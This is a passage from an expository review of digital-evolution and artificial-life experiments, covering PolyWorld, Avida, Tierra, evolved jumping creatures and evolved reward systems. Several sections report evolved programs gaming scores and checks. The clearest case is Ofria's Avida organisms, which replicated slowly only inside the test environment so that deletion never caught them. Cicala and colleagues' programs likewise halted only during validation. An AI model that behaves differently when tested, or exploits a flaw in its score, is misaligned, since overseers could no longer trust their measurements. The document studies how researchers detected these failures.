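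In the follow-up, *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2026), agents with larger networks used more energy. Some populations lived with four seasons for all 1,100 generations. Others had no seasonal change for the first 100 or 200 generations, then moved to four seasons suddenly or gradually. Populations that moved suddenly ended with larger networks than those that had always lived with seasons. For populations that moved gradually, networks ended larger only if the colours changed unpredictably.

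With unpredictable colours, both groups that had started in the stable world also collected more food, despite having spent fewer generations with four seasons. Heesom-Green and colleagues conclude that large networks evolve where food is easy to get and later help in harder places. But the early generations may also have left other useful traits, such as better learning rules. Separating the effect of size from that of other traits would require comparing networks of different sizes with the same history. The evidence that the stable world favoured growth is also weak, because network size there had a correlation of only 0.037 with generation number. Networks there mostly avoided the shrinkage seen elsewhere.

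### Large worlds without a score

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) studied populations of more than 60,000 agents without scoring them. The largest grid had over a million cells. Each agent had its own neural network of fixed size and needed water, energy and biomass to live and breed.

In these worlds, the total biomass stays constant. A parent supplies its child from its own stores, and an agent that dies leaves what it carried in the cell where it stood. Every action uses energy, and resting uses the least. Reproduction takes only one parent, so agents don't need to find mates.

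In a world covered by water, Bejjani and colleagues compared agents that could see the 7 by 7 cells around them with agents that had only a compass and a sense of what lay in their own cell. The table gives averages over four runs of each kind on a 512 by 512 grid.

| | **With vision** | **Without vision** |
|---|---|---|
| **Population** | 16,345 | 7,323 |
| **Share of actions spent moving** | 26% | 42% |
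| **Share of actions spent eating** | 53% | 40% |
| **Share of all biomass held by agents** | 37% | 19% |

The sighted agents moved less and ate more, because more of their moves led to food. Little movement therefore does not reliably indicate a degenerate strategy. Agents that saw only 3 by 3 cells behaved much like blind agents, and widening the view from 7 by 7 to 9 by 9 made almost no difference.

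The blind agents often gathered in the corners of the world, while sighted agents almost never formed clusters. Since the worlds were otherwise the same, this comparison is better evidence about clustering than Yaeger's observations of a program he kept changing. However, Bejjani and colleagues identified the clusters by eye. Neither of the explanations for PolyWorld's colonies applies here, because births added no energy and agents did not need mates. An agent with a compass can reach a corner by always heading in the same two directions. Biomass from dead agents stays where it falls, so a crowded corner may also have held food for those that remained. Bejjani and colleagues did not test either possibility.

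The compass also made it possible for agents to forage on land. In a world with a beach, agents that wandered ashore died there, taking biomass out of the water where the others lived. Without a compass, all four populations on the 512 by 512 grid died out. With one, all four populations evolved agents that walked inland, collected the biomass and returned to the water. Across 192 further runs, populations died out about 25 times as often on a 128 by 128 grid as on a 512 by 512 grid.

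When Bejjani and colleagues supplied more food by raising the share of cells that started with biomass from 1/16 to 1/2, the average peak population rose from 1,608 to 5,353, inland foraging appeared more consistently, and fewer populations died out. They attribute this to the larger populations, which produce more mutations for selection to act on. Scarcity may make a skill more valuable, but it also reduces the number of organisms in which the skill could arise.

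In Bejjani and colleagues' simulation, an attack normally killed every agent it hit. When they halved the damage, sighted agents attacked less, spent more time moving and eating, and formed larger populations. A kill leaves food behind, so weaker attacks make predation a less efficient way to get food.

### Rules that favour crowding

Crowding was a by-product of the rules in these worlds, but a designer can also reward it directly. *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) describes a simulator in which each cell of a 100 by 100 grid can hold one organism with its own neural network. An organism surrounded by eight chemically similar neighbours gains 0.5 units of energy and loses 5 points of hunger per step. One with fewer than two close genetic relatives beside it gains 10 points of hunger per step, and organisms die when their hunger reaches 150.

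Other rules penalize crowding. Each close relative beyond six adds 10 points of hunger per step, and every organism's energy use rises steeply once the population exceeds 800. At 2,000 organisms, it is about 86 times the basic rate. The bonus for being surrounded exceeds this energy use only while the population is below about 1,190.

Ge and Cheng did not remove these rules one at a time, so their runs cannot show how much clustering each one causes, but the arithmetic shows which kind of cluster the rules favour. A young organism's hunger rises by 1 point per step regardless of its neighbours. If its eight neighbours are all both chemically similar and close relatives, its hunger rises by 1 + 20 − 5 = 16 points per step, and it dies after about ten steps. If all eight are chemically similar but only two to six count as close relatives, its hunger falls by 4 points per step. The simulator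 judges kinship partly from the networks' connection strengths, so an organism is safest among neighbours that share its chemistry but have different connection strengths.

Breeding can add energy too. A newborn starts with 10 units, while its parent loses only 1 in a species of up to 40 members, much as in the early versions of PolyWorld. The parent's loss rises with the size of the species and reaches 10 units at 400 members, but the simulator regularly reclassifies disconnected groups as separate species. A small, isolated cluster can therefore keep breeding while each parent loses far less energy than its offspring receives.

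## What happens when the designer adds a reward?

Energy rules change what it takes to survive, but an organism can usually survive without walking, jumping or doing arithmetic. A designer who wants one of these abilities can reward it. The simplest way is to score organisms on the ability and breed from the best. The designer can also give organisms extra energy or processor time whenever they perform a task, or give each one an inherited reward signal that guides its learning and let that signal evolve. Researchers have tried all three methods, and each has sometimes favoured something other than the intended ability.

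### Scores for speed and height

When Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for average speed, he got tall towers that fell over. A rigid tower that topples onto its side moves its centre sideways by about half its height. Over a ten-second trial, a hypothetical 10-metre tower would average 0.5 metres per second, and a 20-metre tower 1 metre per second. Some of the creatures also somersaulted, which carried them further. Every increase in height raises the score a little, whereas a leg adds speed only once it has a joint that moves in a useful rhythm and a foot that grips.

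When Sims bred creatures for jumping, some knocked the corners of two of their body parts together. This triggered an error in the collision code that threw them into the air. Sims fixed the code, and the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work using a different simulator, also tried to evolve creatures that jumped. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. According to Lehman and colleagues, this produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but it occasionally also produced tall towers that never moved. The towers scored well because a tall creature's centre of gravity is high even when it doesn't jump.

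Krcah then changed the score to measure how far from the ground a creature's initially lowest block got, so a motionless tower scored nothing. But some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their scores were almost ten times better. They had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air. Because the foot had started as the lowest block, its height counted as a jump. If the program had rechecked which block was lowest at every moment, the head on the ground would have kept the score close to zero.

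A sound score can also fail if the simulated world has a flaw, as happened when Nick Cheney evolved soft-bodied robots to travel. His simulator saved computation by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The bodies evolved to have only a few cells, and the steps became so long that the bottom cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them back up, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The robots did travel, but on energy that the simulator had created by mistake. In response, Cheney raised the minimum body size, changed the calculation of the time step and increased the damping on contact with the ground.

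Lehman and colleagues argue that evolution can often reach a loophole in a score more easily than the intended result. They think such loopholes are probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. Their collection cannot show how common they are. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose the best of 90 submissions, so cases where a score worked as intended were unlikely to be included.

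### A score for complex brains

PolyWorld normally leaves selection to survival and mating, but Yaeger also ran it as an ordinary genetic algorithm, in which the program chooses parents by score. In a few of these runs he scored agents on neural complexity, a measure from information theory that is high when neurons share a lot of information without all doing the same thing.

Neural complexity must have looked like a promising target, because in earlier runs that didn't select for it, it had risen while the agents were evolving to stay near a large patch of food and later to use a smaller one behind barriers. *Polyworld Movies* describes one of the runs that did select for it. Complexity grew to roughly three times the highest level in the earlier runs, and the agents' behaviour changed over the generations, but they never took much notice of the food.

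The two sets of runs also took place in different worlds. In the scored run, the food patch kept moving and barriers slowly grew between its locations, and natural selection had not done well in that setting either. So the comparison can't show whether the score made agents worse at finding food, only that complexity can triple without making them good at it. The measure depends only on how neurons in a brain relate to one another, so a brain can raise its score through activity that has no use outside the brain. Yaeger concluded that not all forms of neural complexity are useful in evolution, and that researchers may need to consider where the complexity comes from.

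### Payment in processor time

A designer can replace natural selection with a score, or keep natural selection and reward certain behaviors with faster reproduction. The best-known system that does the latter is Avida. *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (Adami and Brown, 1994) introduced it as a relative of Tierra. Avida's programs live on a two-dimensional grid, interact locally and copy themselves. They can also read in numbers, and a program that outputs the result of a logic operation on them, such as AND, receives extra processor time, so it runs and copies itself faster.

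Suppose that a program needs *n* steps to copy itself and *t* more to perform a task, and that the payment multiplies its speed by *b*. Its birth rate changes from 1/*n* to *b*/(*n* + *t*), so the task is worth performing if

*b* > 1 + *t*/*n*.

With invented values of *n* = 800, *t* = 80 and *b* = 2, a program that performs the task has 2/1.1 = 1.82 times as many offspring as one that does not. A program that performs the task but cannot copy itself has no offspring, however fast it runs.

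### Ofria's replication test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, once tried to stop organisms from benefiting from rewards for performing tasks. He was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and it was hard to tell whether a lineage did well because it performed tasks and so replicated faster, or because mutations did it less harm. Ofria decided to hold replication rates constant by removing every mutation that raised them.

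He set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. The system then deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates remained constant for a while, as he expected, and then began to rise.

Ofria eventually found that he had been giving organisms the same inputs in every test. The population now consisted of organisms that stopped replicating when they received those inputs. They seemed not to replicate at all in the test, so the system kept them. In the population, they received other inputs and replicated quickly.

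This behavior could evolve without any organism being aware of the test. One possible route takes two mutations. The first makes a program halt on the test inputs, which has almost no effect elsewhere because those inputs rarely occur. The second makes the program faster. That would normally get the organism deleted, but this program halts in the test before the system can measure any gain. Ofria's rule deleted every organism that was fast in the test, so the only fast organisms left were those that were fast only outside it.

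He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution that organisms met in the population, so that no input could identify the test. Replication rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time, depending on chance. For example, a program could perform a task only when an input number was odd.

Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that performs a task half of the time, and some arithmetic shows why this pays. Suppose that the task doubles the replication rate. A mutant that always performs it always fails the test. Of 100 mutants that perform it half of the time, about 50 will happen not to perform it in the test, and the system keeps those. In the population, their average replication rate is

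0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5

times that of ordinary organisms. If ordinary organisms double in number every generation, 100 of them become 400 after two generations. The 50 surviving mutants also become 400, since 50 × 2³ = 400, and after that they are ahead.

Their mutated offspring have to pass the test as well. Let *u* be the share of births with a mutation, and suppose that the system deletes the half of those offspring that perform the task in the test. The lineage still outgrows ordinary organisms if

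1.5(1 − *u*/2) > 1,

which is true whenever *u* is below two thirds. Even if half of all births carried a mutation, the lineage would grow 1.125 times as fast.

Ofria finally abandoned the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each lineage and, as the simulation ran, removed any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer escape removal by replicating slowly only during the test, because the system now measured them where they reproduced. Lehman and colleagues report that this worked, but their account is an anecdote and does not include the number of runs or how many generations each stage took.

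### Random programs rewarded for arithmetic

Avida's designers supply its first organism and a copy instruction. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (July 2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues rewarded programs for arithmetic before any of them could reproduce. They used the same kind of Z80 world as Jha and colleagues, again with random 32-byte programs. The team divided 524,288 programs equally among 32 niches. Each niche was a grid of 128 by 128 cells with its own polynomial to calculate, such as *n*² + *n*.

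Before a program interacted with a partner, the simulator tested it on three different numbers from 0 to 15. A program that got all three right interacted with probability 1, less a penalty for long running times. A program that failed still interacted with probability 0.3. Correct answers only gave a program more chances to copy itself, if it could. As in Avida, they did not themselves produce offspring, but unlike in Avida, they did not speed up copying either.

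Programs that could both copy themselves and calculate evolved from random bytes, but the first successful replicators could not calculate. They copied themselves two bytes at a time with a chain of instructions that filled the whole program, leaving no room for arithmetic. As they displaced programs that could calculate, the number of solved tasks fell despite the reward. A second kind of replicator used a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. It needed as few as four bytes to copy itself, which left 28 for arithmetic. As it took over, the number of solved tasks recovered and grew.

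The compact replicators took over more slowly when Cicala and colleagues removed the tasks. When they disabled the block-copying instruction and all but one of its close relatives, programs evolved a copying loop using the remaining one. This loop reliably replaced the long replicators only when there were tasks to solve. Without tasks, the replacement was still incomplete after ten million rounds. The reward for arithmetic therefore seems to have influenced how programs reproduced, even though nobody had scored that. However, the tasks were not the only difference, because every program in the runs without tasks also interacted with probability 1.

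Some programs came to behave differently in the test and in reproduction, as Ofria's organisms had. The penalty for long running times caused this. A validated program interacted with probability

1 − *Ck*/512,

where *k* is the average number of steps it ran in the test, up to a maximum of 512, and *C* is the strength of the penalty, normally 0.3. A program that ran for all 512 steps had a probability of 0.7, while one that stopped after 50 had 0.97. Stopping early is risky, though, because the same code also has to copy the program later. The simulator put the input number in a register called D during the test and set D to zero during reproduction. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that halted only if D was not zero. They gave their answer, stopped, and kept the copying code for the real interaction.

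Cicala and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each of eight penalty strengths. Stronger penalties were clearly correlated with shorter running times (−0.61) and weakly correlated with this conditional halting (0.21). The programs still had to calculate the right answer, and they saved steps, which was the purpose of the penalty. Unlike the behavior of Ofria's organisms, theirs did not obscure anything the researchers wanted to measure. The same mechanism would have been a problem if Cicala and colleagues had used the test to find out how programs reproduce.

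The test also paid for answers that were only partly right. A program that is correct on 12 of the 16 possible inputs gets three random ones right with probability

(12 × 11 × 10)/(16 × 15 × 14) = 0.39.

Ignoring the running-time penalty, such a program would interact with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.39 = 0.57, almost twice the rate of a program that always fails. Cicala and colleagues kept these programs from distorting their results by counting successes more strictly. They considered a niche to have solved its task only when at least 10% of its programs were right on all 16 inputs.

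A reward alone did not produce the harder solutions. When Cicala and colleagues gave the whole population a single task, populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, and these were the simplest ones. Giving partial credit for numerically close answers made no significant difference. Populations did much better in the standard set-up, where one pairing in 20 drew its partner from the whole population, so that code from an easier task could reach a harder one. A series of tasks that started with 2*n* and *n*² + *n*, based on the ancestry of successful programs, led to more quadratic and cubic solutions than the more obvious series that started with *n*, *n*² and *n*³.

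Programs did even better on the harder tasks when the simulator copied them, because they could then use all 32 bytes for arithmetic. Requiring organisms to copy themselves is therefore a handicap if the designer only wants correct answers.

### Rewards that evolve

The rewards described so far act on populations, and the organisms that earn them need not learn. An organism that does learn needs a way to tell during its life whether an action was good. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, call this a motivation system. Pain, for example, discourages many actions that damage an animal. They argue that the system has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

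David Ackley and Michael Littman's *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992) describes a simulation in which nobody scores the agents. They live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores that hunt them, and trees to hide in. The lecture notes *GAs in Scientific Models* explain that an agent with enough stored energy clones itself or mates with a neighbour.

Each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network converts what the agent senses into a single number, which represents how good its situation is. The agent inherits this network and cannot change it. The action network chooses movements. It starts with inherited settings, but learning adjusts them after every step. If *E*ₜ is the evaluation at time *t*, the learning signal is

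*r*ₜ = *E*ₜ − *E*ₜ₋₁,

so the agent becomes more likely to repeat a movement that raised the evaluation. Selection never sees *E* directly. It favours an evaluation network only if agents that learn from it leave more offspring.

Most of the evolved evaluations made sense, rating food as good and carnivores as bad. Christian (2020), in *The Alignment Problem*, a popular history based partly on interviews with researchers, describes some of the odder ones. Some agents learned to approach food only when it lay to the north. Littman recalled that when he and Ackley filled such gaps, the agents "became so good at eating that they ate themselves to death". It is unclear from this account whether overeating harmed the agents directly or used up the plants, but either way a more consistent liking for food left them worse off.

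Agents that liked being near trees were more likely to have shelter when a carnivore appeared, so the preference spread. But the longer an agent lived, the better it learned to stay near trees, until it stopped leaving them and starved. Ackley called this "tree senility".

An invented example shows how learning could do this. Suppose that an agent's evaluation is 1 beside a tree and falls by 0.1 with each cell of distance, and that food lies three cells away. Each step towards the food lowers the evaluation, so learning makes the agent less likely to take it. A young agent has learned little, so it still wanders off now and then and eats what it finds. An old agent has learned to stay beside the tree, so the inherited preference, which was useful while the agent acted on it poorly, now keeps it from the food.

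Christian writes that evolution never selected against tree senility because it always began after the agents had reached reproductive age. This is also the usual explanation for ageing in animals. However, these agents bred whenever they had enough energy, so one that had kept eating might have bred again. Selection against tree senility would then have been weak rather than absent. If one agent in 20 lived long enough to become senile and would otherwise have had one more child, the loss would average only 0.05 children per agent, and protection from carnivores early in life could easily outweigh it.

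Inherited goals can also go wrong without doing visible harm. Suppose an agent's action network steers it away from carnivores from birth. The agent then rarely gets close enough to a carnivore to learn from it, so a mutation that makes its evaluation network rate carnivores as good has little effect and may spread. Ackley and Littman called this the shielding effect, because the good instinct protects the bad goal from selection. The goal can become dangerous later if the instinct changes or the agents learn more from each encounter.

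It is hard to establish how often any of this happened. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) note that the original work reported few of its settings and no statistical tests, and that its code was not available. They rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials for each type of agent. Each trial ended when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps. The table compares how long populations with neural networks lasted with how long agents that moved at random did.

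| Type of agent | Average survival (steps) |
|---|---|
| **Learning and evolution** | 1,075 |
| **Learning only** | 1,015 |
| **Fixed random networks** | 905 |
| **Random movement** | 864 |
| **Evolution only** | 837 |

Learning alone did better than evolution alone, as in the original, but evolution had little time to improve anything in 2,000 steps. The new trials are also too short to confirm or refute the shielding effect, which Ackley and Littman observed in runs of more than three million steps. The controller's design mattered a great deal too. Agents that used a short list of learned rules instead of a neural network lasted 1,149 steps with learning alone, longer than neural agents with both learning and evolution.

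### Attraction to predators and pitfalls

Modern computers allow much longer runs. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated up to 450 prey and 50 predators for 10.24 million steps, enough for about 500 generations of prey. Each animal began life with a random neural network and had to learn all its behaviour from a reward

*r* = *w*ₑ*n* + 0.01*w*ₘ*m* + 0.1*w*ₛ*s* + 0.1*w*ₚ*p*,

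where *n* is the number of items it has just eaten, *m* is its effort in moving, and *s* and *p* are the closeness of the nearest prey and the nearest predator. The quantities *m*, *s* and *p* lie between 0 and 1. Only the four weights were inherited, with mutations. If a prey animal has *w*ₑ = 10 and *w*ₚ = −20 (invented values), a predator at *p* = 0.5 costs it 1 unit of reward per step, so ten steps near the predator cancel out one item of food.

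A negative *w*ₚ acts as fear, and it was dominant among the prey in three of the five standard runs. In the other two, most prey found it rewarding to be near predators and very rewarding to be near other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had made individual fear less necessary. One run offers some support for this, as its prey split into two lineages. The sociable lineage lived in larger groups and was often attracted to predators. The fearful lineage was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. The two coexisted for millions of steps before the fearful lineage became more numerous.

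In another experiment, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls. Touching a pitfall took away 10 units of energy, as much as ten food items provided, and an agent needed between 20 and 30 units to breed. In all five reported runs, the agents evolved to find pitfalls rewarding, and many died beside one.

Pitfalls probably became rewarding because uneaten food collected around them. New food appeared at random places, but agents presumably grazed less near the pitfalls or died before they could finish the food there. An agent that approached pitfalls gained energy overall if it found more than ten extra food items for each fall. Kanagawa and Doya only suspect this explanation, and their map of deaths comes from a single run. One test would be to move the extra food away from the pitfalls, which should end the attraction if the explanation is right.

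The reported runs also leave out populations that died out, including two of seven in the pitfall experiment, and the rewards may have gone most wrong in those populations. Kanagawa and Doya do describe one such run, in which predators with especially large mouths evolved a strong liking for food and for the sight of prey, the prey population collapsed, and the predators became extinct. In most of the large-mouthed populations that survived, the reward for eating was negative. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this may have kept hunting sustainable. But a predator that holds back leaves more prey for its rivals as well as for itself, so selection between individuals would not normally favour restraint. Predators with large mouths may instead have caught enough prey by bumping into them, in which case the reward for eating made little difference and could drift below zero.

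### What the rewards selected, and how researchers noticed

| Reward | What it favoured | What revealed this |
|---|---|---|
| **Height of a jump** | Tall bodies that stood still or somersaulted | Unusually high scores, then watching the creatures |
| **Neural complexity** | Complex brains that did not lead agents to food | Watching how agents behaved around food |
| **Processor time for tasks, with faster mutants deleted** | Organisms that were slow only in the test | Rising replication rates in the population |
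| **More interactions for quick, correct answers** | Programs that calculated, some of which halted only in the test | Running the same programs under both conditions |
| **An evolved reward for learning** | Liking for food, but also for trees or pitfalls | Examining the rewards and where agents died |

In each case, the researchers had to look at something other than the quantity that determined which organisms survived or reproduced. Krcah's scores changed, but a real tenfold improvement in jumping would have produced the same numbers. Ofria's test results looked as they should have because the system had deleted every organism whose results did not. He discovered the problem only because he was also recording how fast organisms replicated in the population.

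A designer who sets a score or a reward at least knows what the rule rewards and can rewrite it. Krcah needed to change only one line of measurement, and Ofria only one condition for deletion. Evolved rewards are harder to correct because each agent has its own and they keep changing. When Ackley and Littman repaired the gaps in their agents' liking for food, the agents did worse. Counting offspring would not have exposed tree senility, because the agents that starved had usually bred already.

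## Why do populations stay in such a state, and what moves them out of it?

A poor strategy can last for thousands of generations even when the simulation's rules would support a better one. Evolving the better strategy may require passing through variants that do worse, or the poor strategy may succeed only because nearly every other organism follows it. Selection can also make a population less able to change. A designer who wants to move a population out of such a state needs to know which of these causes applies, since fixing one may not affect the others.

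### Steps that lower fitness

Biologists often picture evolution as a climb across a landscape, where each point is a possible genome and its height is that genome's fitness. A population on a low hill can reach a higher one only by crossing a valley of less fit genomes.

In Avida, programs can gain processor time by performing logic operations. The hardest of the nine standard operations, EQU, takes two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Programs have to build it from at least five uses of NAND, the only logic operation in their instruction set. The shortest program that performs EQU uses nearly 20 instructions that must fit together exactly. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) recounts an experiment in which Richard Lenski and colleagues also rewarded the eight simpler operations, with more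 processor time for the harder ones. EQU then evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The most complex operations emerged only when simpler ones were also rewarded.

Mutations that bring no immediate reward are a major obstacle to evolving a new operation. Suppose a program needs 800 steps to copy itself, and a half-built operation adds 80 steps and brings no reward. The mutant then has 800/880 times as many offspring as its rivals. If an ordinary program leaves one surviving offspring on average, the mutant founds a line that averages 1/(1 − 800/880) = 11 programs, itself included, before dying out. If one birth in 1,000 brings the mutation that completes the operation, about 1% of such lines complete it. If the operation needs a second unrewarded mutation that adds another 80 steps, only about one line in 15,000 does.

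### Mutation rates that fall too low

Wide valleys also affect how often organisms mutate. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) first measured which mutation rate was best for Avida populations in the long run. Each population had 3,600 programs of 100 instructions and evolved for about 15,000 generations. Each of the 77 rewarded logic functions doubled a program's speed. Clune and colleagues tried 15 fixed mutation rates, with 50 runs at each, and found that about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation was best.

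They then let the rate itself evolve, starting either above or below this optimum. The table compares the final fitness of these populations with that of populations held at the optimum. The last column gives the number of times fitness doubled.

| Mutation rate | Final fitness relative to the ancestor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed at 4.6** | 10^14.45 | 48 |
| **Evolving, starting at 10** | 10^4.61 | 15 |
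| **Evolving, starting at 0.001** | 10^1.23 | 4 |

The evolved rates ended orders of magnitude below the optimum, though still above zero. In populations that started at 10, the rate fell to the optimum and then kept falling.

At 4.6 mutations per genome, fewer than one copy in 100 is exact, and most mutations that have any effect are harmful. A lineage that mutates less avoids this loss immediately, while the benefits of mutation come later. Clune and colleagues tested this explanation by having organisms with the best long-term mutation rate compete against otherwise identical ones that never mutated. The organisms that never mutated eliminated their rivals in all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations, even though they could not improve any further.

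To test whether valleys were responsible, the team built a simpler world in which a genome had ten positions and fitness depended only on how many of them held a certain instruction. The instruction switched between helpful and harmful every 300 generations. Without a valley, or with a narrow one, the evolved mutation rates came close to the optimum. As the valley widened, the optimal rate rose and the evolved rate fell.

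A decline in the mutation rate reinforces itself. If crossing a valley takes four mutations at once, halving the mutation rate makes a crossing about 16 times rarer, which gives even lower rates more time to spread before any organism crosses. In one set of contests, lineages with the optimal rate took over in 149 of 250 runs against lineages with a quarter of that rate. When one member of the optimal-rate lineage started on the far side of the valley, that lineage took over in 242.

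*Mutation Rate Evolution* argues for the opposite tendency. A lineage with a high mutation rate gains at once when it finds a beneficial mutation, and the high rate spreads along with that mutation, while a lineage with a low rate sheds its harmful mutations only slowly. Clune and colleagues discuss a related prediction, that mutation rates can rise until a population dies out, and reply that it appears to assume a fitness landscape without valleys. Their own results support both views to some extent. In populations that started with a very low mutation rate, the rate rose temporarily but never came within a factor of 100 of the optimum.

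### Robust programs and bloat

When organisms cannot lower their mutation rate, selection may favour genomes that mutations damage less. Zaman and colleagues summarise earlier Avida research in which populations with high mutation rates evolved towards lower but flatter parts of the fitness landscape. The earlier researchers called this "survival of the flattest".

Suppose a share *h* of mutations is fatal and the rest have no effect. With *U* mutations per genome on average, a program that makes *w* copies per generation leaves *w*e^(−*hU*) living ones. Compare a fast, fragile program (*w* = 4, *h* = 0.9) with a slower, robust one (*w* = 3, *h* = 0.4). At *U* = 0.1, the fragile program leaves 3.66 living copies and the robust one 2.88. At *U* = 1, the fragile program leaves 1.63 and the robust one 2.01. They leave equal numbers at *U* = ln(4/3)/0.5, or about 0.58. Above that rate, a population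 of robust programs resists invasion by a fragile mutant that copies itself a third faster, because too many of the mutant's offspring die.

Useless code can provide similar protection. In genetic programming, where a computer breeds programs to perform a task, the programs often fill up with code that has no effect, which practitioners call bloat. One proposed explanation is that this code shields the working code from harmful changes. Suppose that each birth alters one instruction, chosen at random. In a program with only 20 working instructions, every change hits working code, but adding 80 inert instructions reduces that to one change in five. Selection can then favour longer programs even if they perform the task no better.

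Whether inert code gives this protection depends on how variation works. In Tierra, copying errors occur at a fixed rate per instruction, so 20 working instructions average the same number of errors whether or not 80 inert ones surround them. Inert code may even do harm there, because an error in it can create a stray template that sends a processor to the wrong place.

### Programs too long to copy

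Populations that mutate too much for their genome length have the opposite problem, which may have killed the two Tierra communities whose dominant programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. If copying errors affect one instruction in 1,000, a program of length *L* produces an exact copy with a probability of about e^(−*L*/1000). This is 92% for the 80-instruction ancestor, 50% for a program of 700 instructions and 25% for one of 1,400. In a full soup, the average program can leave only one surviving offspring, so a type that copies itself exactly a quarter of the time needs about four times the average number of births to maintain its numbers. These figures are a worst case because some errors are harmless.

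Longer programs also mean smaller populations. A soup that holds 375 copies of the ancestor, along with their unfinished offspring, has room for only about 30 programs of 1,000 instructions. A few faulty births can then eliminate the last good copies. Ray reports that a chaotic period in one community left only a few programs that could still replicate, and their offspring were sterile. Another community died abruptly when he raised the mutation rate to a high level.

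Avida populations could respond to harmful mutations by evolving a lower mutation rate, but Ray had fixed the rate in Tierra. Selection could still have favoured shorter programs, and why this did not happen in time is unclear. Perhaps each increase in length brought an immediate advantage that outweighed the extra errors until the population was too small to recover.

Other communities of large programs survived their periods of rapid change. During these periods, many programs could replicate but none bred true, and at the most chaotic times none even produced offspring of its own length. The communities left their old state without any change in the rules, and eventually settled down again.

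### Rivals that set the terms

*Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) argues that the landscape picture cannot explain an open-ended growth of complexity. The picture also misleads when fitness depends on other organisms, since the height of each point then changes with the population. In the invented game of stayers and roamers, roaming is one mutation away and no valley separates the two strategies. Roaming fails only because almost every organism a roamer meets is a stayer.

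Such a population can change if roamers meet each other often enough. Let *r* be the share of a rare roamer's encounters that are with other roamers. The roamer earns 3*r* + 1(1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r*, while the stayers around it earn 2, so roaming spreads when *r* is above one half. Local neighbourhoods, which saved hosts from parasites in several simulations, could also let roamers in a cluster meet each other this often. But they protect clusters of stayers in the same way, so neighbourhoods alone do not favour the better strategy.

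Two populations can also keep each other from changing. In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack described "mediocre stable states", in which coevolving players stop improving before they become good at the game. Each side does well enough against the opponents it meets, and neither puts the other under selection pressure to change.

A common type can also prevail by taking part in most of the competition. In the grid model that Horiguchi and Sayama studied, each contest is between the patterns that contain two randomly chosen occupied cells. A pattern that holds a share *q* of the occupied cells takes part in 1 − (1 − *q*)² of the contests, or 75% if it holds half the cells. Large patterns therefore get more chances to copy themselves.

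On grids of up to 300 by 300 cells, patterns stayed at an average of two or three cells. On grids of 320 by 320 and larger, between 50% and 70% of runs ended with one huge pattern that monopolised copying, and the average score usually fell as patterns grew. The contest rules suggest why a higher score offers little defence, since a small pattern that beats the giant copies itself over only a few of the giant's cells.

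In smaller worlds, the edges of the grid had kept giants from taking over by cutting off parts of growing patterns. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, giants took over in 29 of 30 runs, including runs on the smaller grids. Making a world larger or removing its borders may therefore help one strategy exclude the others.

### New resources for new types

The obvious first remedy is to change a faulty rule. After Yaeger repaired PolyWorld's handling of energy, static colonies were no longer the usual outcome. Ofria had to make several repairs to Avida before he could hold replication rates constant. Such repairs make the old strategy less advantageous, but they don't determine which strategy evolves next.

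Another remedy is to give organisms more than one niche, or way to survive. According to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, Avida's users ran the system with a single niche for the first seven years because they wanted to understand the simple case before adding others. *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013) notes that Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria (2002) and Stephanie Chow and colleagues (2004) then used Avida to study adaptive radiation, in which one type of organism rapidly diversifies into many, each with its own way of life.

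Limited resources make this possible because a crowded resource yields less to each user. Suppose one resource flows in at 100 units per time step and another at 50, and a different logic operation unlocks each. If all 150 organisms in a population use the first, each gets two thirds of a unit. The first mutant that can use the second gets all 50 units. Its descendants spread until about 50 organisms use the second resource and 100 use the first, with one unit each. Neither type can then replace the other, because if either becomes rarer, each of its members gets more. If the reward for each operation were unlimited, an organism would get the same amount however many others performed it, and the single best combination of operations would tend to take over.

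*Evolved digital ecosystems*, which examines how long such communities last, reports that they were remarkably stable and did not lose much diversity in the long run. According to Olson (2013) in *Evolving ecosystems can change more than previously thought*, the team let Avida communities evolve for 500,000 updates, or roughly 60,000 generations, then took a snapshot and followed them further.

This remedy adds other strategies alongside the old one without necessarily removing it. The designer decides which resources exist and which operations unlock them, but does not rank the strategies. If the list of resources is fixed, it offers no new ways to live once organisms use them all, so a diverse community can stagnate just as a uniform one can.

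### Parasites that evolve with their hosts

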